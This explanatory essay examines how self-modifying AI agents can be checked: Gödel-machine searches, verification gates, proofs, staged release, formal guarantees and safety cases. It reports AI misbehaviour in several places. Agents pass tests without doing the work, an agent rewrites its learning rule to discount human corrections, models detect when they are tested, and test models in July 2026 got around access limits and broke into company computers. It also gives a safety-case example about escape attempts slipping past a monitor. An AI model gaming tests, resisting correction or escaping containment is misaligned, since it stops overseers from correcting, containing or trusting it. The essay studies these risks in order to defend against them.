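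Testing the winner on fresh problems removes the effect of luck if the new score replaces the old one. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine instead combines the results on the first 60 problems with those on 140 new ones. If luck raised an agent's score on the first 60 by 10 points, its combined score is still 3 points too high on average.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine accounts for luck by choosing its final agent according to a pessimistic estimate of each agent's true success rate, at the low end of the plausible range. An agent that has solved all 3 of its problems might have a true success rate as low as 32%, while one that has solved 45 of 60 is very unlikely to have a rate below 60%, so the machine chooses the second agent.

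Longer tests don't help if the score measures the wrong thing, as with the time limits that favoured quick agents over careful ones. A larger search can make this worse. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has found a way to pass the tests without doing the work. A search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one, but a search of 100,000 almost certainly will, and such a candidate will probably get the highest score. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, where some of the researchers worked, reports a small-scale case in which a run raised its score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

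### Later systems

Several newer systems change parts of the loop that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. That machine bases each rewrite on one agent's failure on one problem, but a single failure may have many causes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares several agents' attempts at the same problem. If one agent succeeds where another fails, the differences between their methods suggest which behaviors are worth passing on.

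The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem and has no separate phase for self-improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a further successor from 2026, Group-Evolving Agents.

Dream-RSI, one of the systems that Lu analyses, reverses which part is fixed and which can change. It leaves the coding agent as it is and improves the strategy for exploring new ideas, which it tests on recordings of earlier searches. This avoids running new experiments, but Lu points out that replaying a stored history adds no outside information. A strategy can therefore do well on the recordings and still fail in a search that goes beyond them.

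### Experiments on alignment

Developers could use the same kind of search to look for safer agents by changing the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for transparency or better internal safeguards, and mention adding a part that can stop the rest and that the agents can't modify. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic apply trial and error to alignment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). All such work needs a measure of alignment, and selecting the best of many candidates again favours those that were lucky or cheated. The consequences may be worse than with other scores, because developers who trust a misleading alignment score may give the system more freedom.

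A test of present behaviour can also miss changes in how an agent responds to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent is safe only if people can still teach it after it has changed. They describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its rewards, the agent may gradually rewrite its learning rule to give corrections less weight.

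Suppose each rewrite halves the weight the agent gives to corrections. After ten rewrites, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect, though the agent may perform its tasks as well as before and pass every test of its current behaviour. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose testing the learning rule as well, by giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They support the argument with a small artificial experiment and don't claim to have observed the problem in a deployed system.

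## What the limits mean for design and verification

An ideal gate would work without people, answer quickly, accept every good change and no bad one, and leave the agent free to rewrite all of itself. Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues rules out this combination, so a designer has to give up at least one of these properties. Her choice determines which guarantee she can get and what that guarantee depends on.

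| What the designer gives up | Mechanism | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of rewrites | The agent writes changes in a restricted language | Every change it can write has the property | The language offers no hidden way to run other code |
| Completeness | Each change comes with a proof | Every accepted change has the property | The axioms are true |
| Run time | Tests stop after a fixed time | Correct verdicts about what happens within the limit | Nothing important happens later |
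| Full self-modification | The agent can't rewrite a small core | Whatever the core enforces | The agent can't damage or bypass the core |
| Certainty | The gate tests random cases | A low failure rate, with high confidence | The tests resemble real use |
| Full automation | A person decides | None that mathematics can supply | The person judges well and has enough time |

### Restricted languages

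An agent that can only choose a thermostat setting between 15 and 22 degrees needs no verifier, because every change it can make is acceptable. An agent that writes its changes in a more expressive language does need one. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users load small programs called eBPF programs into its core. A verifier first traces the paths a program could take, and rejects the program unless it can establish that the program stops and uses only permitted memory. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs, and attackers have exploited bugs in it.

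Restricting which parts of itself an agent can edit may not restrict the effects of its edits. An agent that can edit only its settings can still run any program if one of those settings holds a script. Similarly, a language-model agent that can rewrite only its prompt still has a great deal of freedom, because the model treats the prompt as instructions.

### Code that comes with a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code* in 1996. The computer that will run the code has a safety policy, and a fixed procedure turns the submitted code into a formula that, if true, implies that the code obeys the policy. Whoever submits the code must attach a proof of this formula. Suppose the policy allows a program to read only cells 0 to 9 of a list, and an agent submits this:

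```
i = the remainder when x is divided by 10
read cell i
```

The formula is "for every whole number *x*, the remainder when *x* is divided by 10 is between 0 and 9", which has a short proof. If somebody later changes the 10 to 12, the procedure produces a different formula, and the old proof doesn't prove it. Checking a proof by computer doesn't require trusting its author, which is useful when the author is an agent that may be trying to get a bad change accepted.

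Finding proofs takes more work than checking them. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes that AI agents search for proofs and a small trusted program checks them. Some proofs depend on a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. In the self-modifying program that counts down from 10, the number in the first line is a simple certificate that the program halts. For systems such as power grids, Ammann suggests training neural networks to serve as certificates.

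### Time limits

A time-limited test measures only the bounded score, but a designer can make the true score equal to it by imposing the same limit in use. If she stops the four-task agent after one minute on every task, it never gives its slow answers. The original version then has a true score of 0, and the two changes that made the agent worse become real improvements. However, the agent can no longer use slow, careful methods.

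The gate also takes time to check a new version. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts work before the check is finished, the agent runs an uncertified program in the meantime. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a second would take 600,000 during a ten-minute check. He proposes halting the agent until the check is complete, which makes it unavailable. Usually, however, a designer can keep the old version running during the check, so that only the improvement is delayed.

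### Random tests

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that statistical certificates have the same problem. In his example, version *t* of an agent answers correctly on inputs 0 to *t* and wrongly on all larger ones, and the gate tests exactly inputs 0 to *t*. Every version passes, though each is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

This works only because the agent's versions fit tests fixed in advance. If the gate instead waits for the agent to submit a version and then picks 20 inputs at random between 0 and 2*t*, the version fails on about half of them, so its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million. Random tests miss rare failures, and they can mislead if the agent recognises them as tests. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers track whether models can detect when they are being tested and set limits beyond which training can't continue, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI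 plans to make training AI models safer*.

### The protected core and the people outside it

A protected core can be an output filter, the gate itself, or the fixed family of rules in the Two-Gate rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest also protecting some of the agent's capacity to learn. They would reserve part of a neural network for future corrections, so that the agent can't use it up pursuing its ordinary rewards.

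Such protection works only if the agent can't get around it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around the limits on their internet access and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolated environments (sandboxing) alone to contain highly capable models.

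Although Moser and colleagues' theorems don't cover human judgement, they do apply to a reviewer who only follows a fixed checklist, because she is carrying out an algorithm. She adds something only when she goes beyond the checklist, for instance by noticing a kind of harm it omits. That takes time, and if an agent proposes 200 changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewers need 50 working hours every day.

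### One change, five checks

Gumbau Mezquita says a designer must give up exactly one of three things: the agent's freedom to change (or the range of behaviour under review), quick verification, or an exact guarantee. In practice, designers often give up a little of each, because different checks miss different errors.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. To respond faster, it proposes to keep the unrefunded balance of each order in memory instead of looking it up for every request:

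```
refund(order, amount):
    if 0 < amount <= balance[order]:
        pay(order, amount)
```

The gate begins with type and permission checks. These confirm that the change affects only the refund module, uses only the payment service and the order database, and never supplies text where the program expects an amount of money. The checks take a moment and cover every possible run, but they don't detect a mix-up between two values of the same type, such as a refund for the wrong order.

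Next, the agent must prove one narrow invariant, that the refunds on an order never exceed its price. The proof fails because the code never lowers the stored balance, so a customer could get two refunds of $60 on a $100 order. The agent adds a line that subtracts each refund from the balance. Now the refunds paid and the stored balance always add up to the price, and the balance never falls below zero, so the invariant holds. The proof doesn't cover refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. It also assumes that only one copy of the program is running.

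The gate then replays 500 past requests, with a limit of ten seconds each. The new version wrongly refuses refunds on orders that customers paid for in two instalments, because it loads only the first payment. After the agent corrects this, the corrected code has to go through the earlier checks again, because the proof applied to the old code. Tests this short can't reveal problems that build up over hours.

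A longer test replays a full day of recorded requests. The program stores 20 kilobytes for each order and handles 1,000 new orders a minute, so it fills its 12 gigabytes of memory after ten hours and crashes. The agent changes the code to discard old entries, and the checks restart. Even the longer test can't show how customers will react to the new version, because the recorded requests stay the same whatever the program does.

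Finally, the shop sends 1% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. A customer asks about a $100 order, and the new version stores the order's balance. The customer then requests a refund, and the old version pays it. A second refund request goes to the new version, which still has the $100 balance stored and pays again. The proof was valid, but the staged release broke its assumption that only one copy was running.

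An alarm that compares refunds with prices detects the error, and the shop restores the old version. This *rollback* doesn't recover the $100. A better design puts the limit in the payment service, which both versions use and the agent can't rewrite. The invariant then holds whatever the refund module does.

Staged release can also miss rare faults. If the new version handles 3,500 requests in a week, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing. An agent might also behave well until the release is complete.

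OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release in which staff saw failures that pre-release tests had missed, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions, and restored limited access.

Rollback is harder if a faulty model has helped to produce its successors, because restoring an earlier model doesn't remove the bad data from the newer ones. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI recommends developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models.

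Several imperfect checks can be much better than one, but only if they fail in different circumstances. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, only one fault in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three use the same recorded requests, they may all miss the same 10%.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The refund invariant is easy to state because prices and payments are entries in a database. "Treat customers fairly" and "don't help anyone cause an epidemic" are much harder to turn into formulas. The main dispute about formal guarantees for AI is over how much of the world people can describe precisely enough to support such guarantees.

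*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general framework with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may establish only that harm is unlikely, for example that its probability is below a stated limit.

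In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof can constrain an agent that people can't outwit. They expect AI to find the proofs, which people can check with simple, trusted programs.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. To apply it, people need an accurate model of the world and accurate measurements of its current state. For many serious threats, such as engineered diseases, he thinks neither is available or likely to be soon. He also points out that people can check a proof about a program anywhere, but checking that a physical machine still matches its description requires inspecting the machine.

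Writing a correct specification is a separate problem from undecidability. Even with a halting oracle, a designer would have to know which molecules are dangerous and whether a technician might disconnect a sensor. Conversely, a perfect specification wouldn't help a gate decide whether an arbitrary program meets it.

Advocates of formal guarantees can reply that a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a warehouse robot's motor can't move it faster than one metre a second, and a barrier keeps people at least three metres away. If the robot cuts its power whenever the barrier opens and stops within half a second, it won't hit anyone who enters at a brisk walk of two metres a second. By the time it stops, the person has covered at most one metre and the robot at most half a metre, so they are still at least a metre and a half apart. This argument doesn't require a model of what the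 robot is trying to do, but it assumes that the motor, barrier and brake work and that the person doesn't run. It also covers only collisions, and a robot that can order chemicals may cause harm in other ways.

Ammann's plan includes some ways to handle uncertain models. A guarantee can cover a range of probabilities when the true ones are unknown. During use, a monitor can compare observations with the model and warn people when the two don't match, and a simpler backup controller can take over. But the monitor can detect only discrepancies in what it measures, and the backup must be safe even when the model is wrong.

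Dickson's objection is strongest against proofs that an AI system will do no serious harm of any kind, and weaker against proofs about software, where engineers have designed most of the relevant world.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, began the Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

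ARIA had also cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that many of the capabilities this part was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's website. An earlier American programme had shown that formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a helicopter that carried people. Such proofs have required much more work as systems grew, and Ammann hopes that AI will change this.

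The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann doesn't attribute its change of direction to Dickson's objection, and still lists energy networks and medical devices as later goals. However, she expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also asks how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them and not another one. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, for example, she suggests checking consistency instead of correctness.

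### Are the theorems a reason for restraint?

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy survey theorems that limit what AI can do or what people can know about it. They sort the theorems into five groups, by whether the obstacle comes from deduction, from cases that an observer can't tell apart, from learning by induction, from trade-offs between goals, or from the amount of computation required. They conclude that the results about deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also warn that some theorems are too specific or depend on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

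Yampolskiy argues from such results that those who want to build superintelligence should first have to show that people can control it. Gumbau Mezquita likewise concludes that an AI system can't be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. CSER and Moser et al. interpret the theorems more narrowly, which still allow reliable checks on systems that engineers have restricted or designed to be checked.

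The lack of a complete guarantee doesn't by itself justify restraint. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner won't crash, but people accept the risk because experience shows that it is small. Yampolskiy's argument also needs the premise that losing control of a superintelligence could be permanent and affect everyone, so that even a small risk would be too great. That premise may be true, but computability theory doesn't establish it.

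The opposing argument is reassuring only if developers build systems that can be checked. Today's leading language models cannot be checked, because they are far larger than the networks that verification tools could handle in 2026. This is a stronger reason for caution than Rice's theorem because it concerns the systems that companies are building, but it would weaken if verification improved.

The theorems also do not prevent rapid self-improvement. An agent that adopts changes without reliable checks can still become more capable, and competition may favour developers who allow this.

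### Safety cases offer evidence

Developers now propose *safety cases*, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a similar standard, that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk.

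*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first three are that the system is too weak to cause one, that other measures would prevent it from doing so, and that it is trustworthy despite being capable of causing one. The fourth, which might be used for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

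An argument about control measures might look like this:

1. The model tries to escape in at most one run in 1,000.
2. When it tries, the monitor misses at most one attempt in 100.
3. The model therefore makes an undetected attempt in at most one run in 100,000.

The third line follows from the first two, but those rest on evidence. If developers tested the monitor on attempts they staged, real attempts may be harder to detect. A formal proof can support one step in a safety case, such as the claim that a filter always runs, without making the whole case a proof. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It wants safety cases to make a clear argument that others can check and, ideally, to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

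OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which OpenAI defines as an evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

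According to The Indian Express, the guidelines include isolated environments that developers repeatedly attack with partly trained models, records of agents' actions that can't be altered, and live monitoring. They cover training by reinforcement learning but not the model's later use. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and IT之家 reports that any of them could veto the training run. People would therefore make the final decision to start a run, but it would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

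A safety case covers a particular system in a particular setting, and training changes the system. A case that developers write before training can't describe the finished model in detail, so it has to rely mainly on isolation, monitoring and other measures around the model. By November 2026, OpenAI required a further safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. A deployed agent that rewrites itself would need either a new review after each important change or a case that covers every change it can make.

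OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what AI systems can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company said developers shouldn't pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before crossing a threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's leaders argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people could understand. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

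OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the figure. Anyone with the model and a fixed set of texts can compute this in limited time. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that results from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

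It would also miss some self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine became better at programming by rewriting its tools and instructions, but never changed its language model's weights. The model's perplexity on any fixed set of texts therefore stayed the same.
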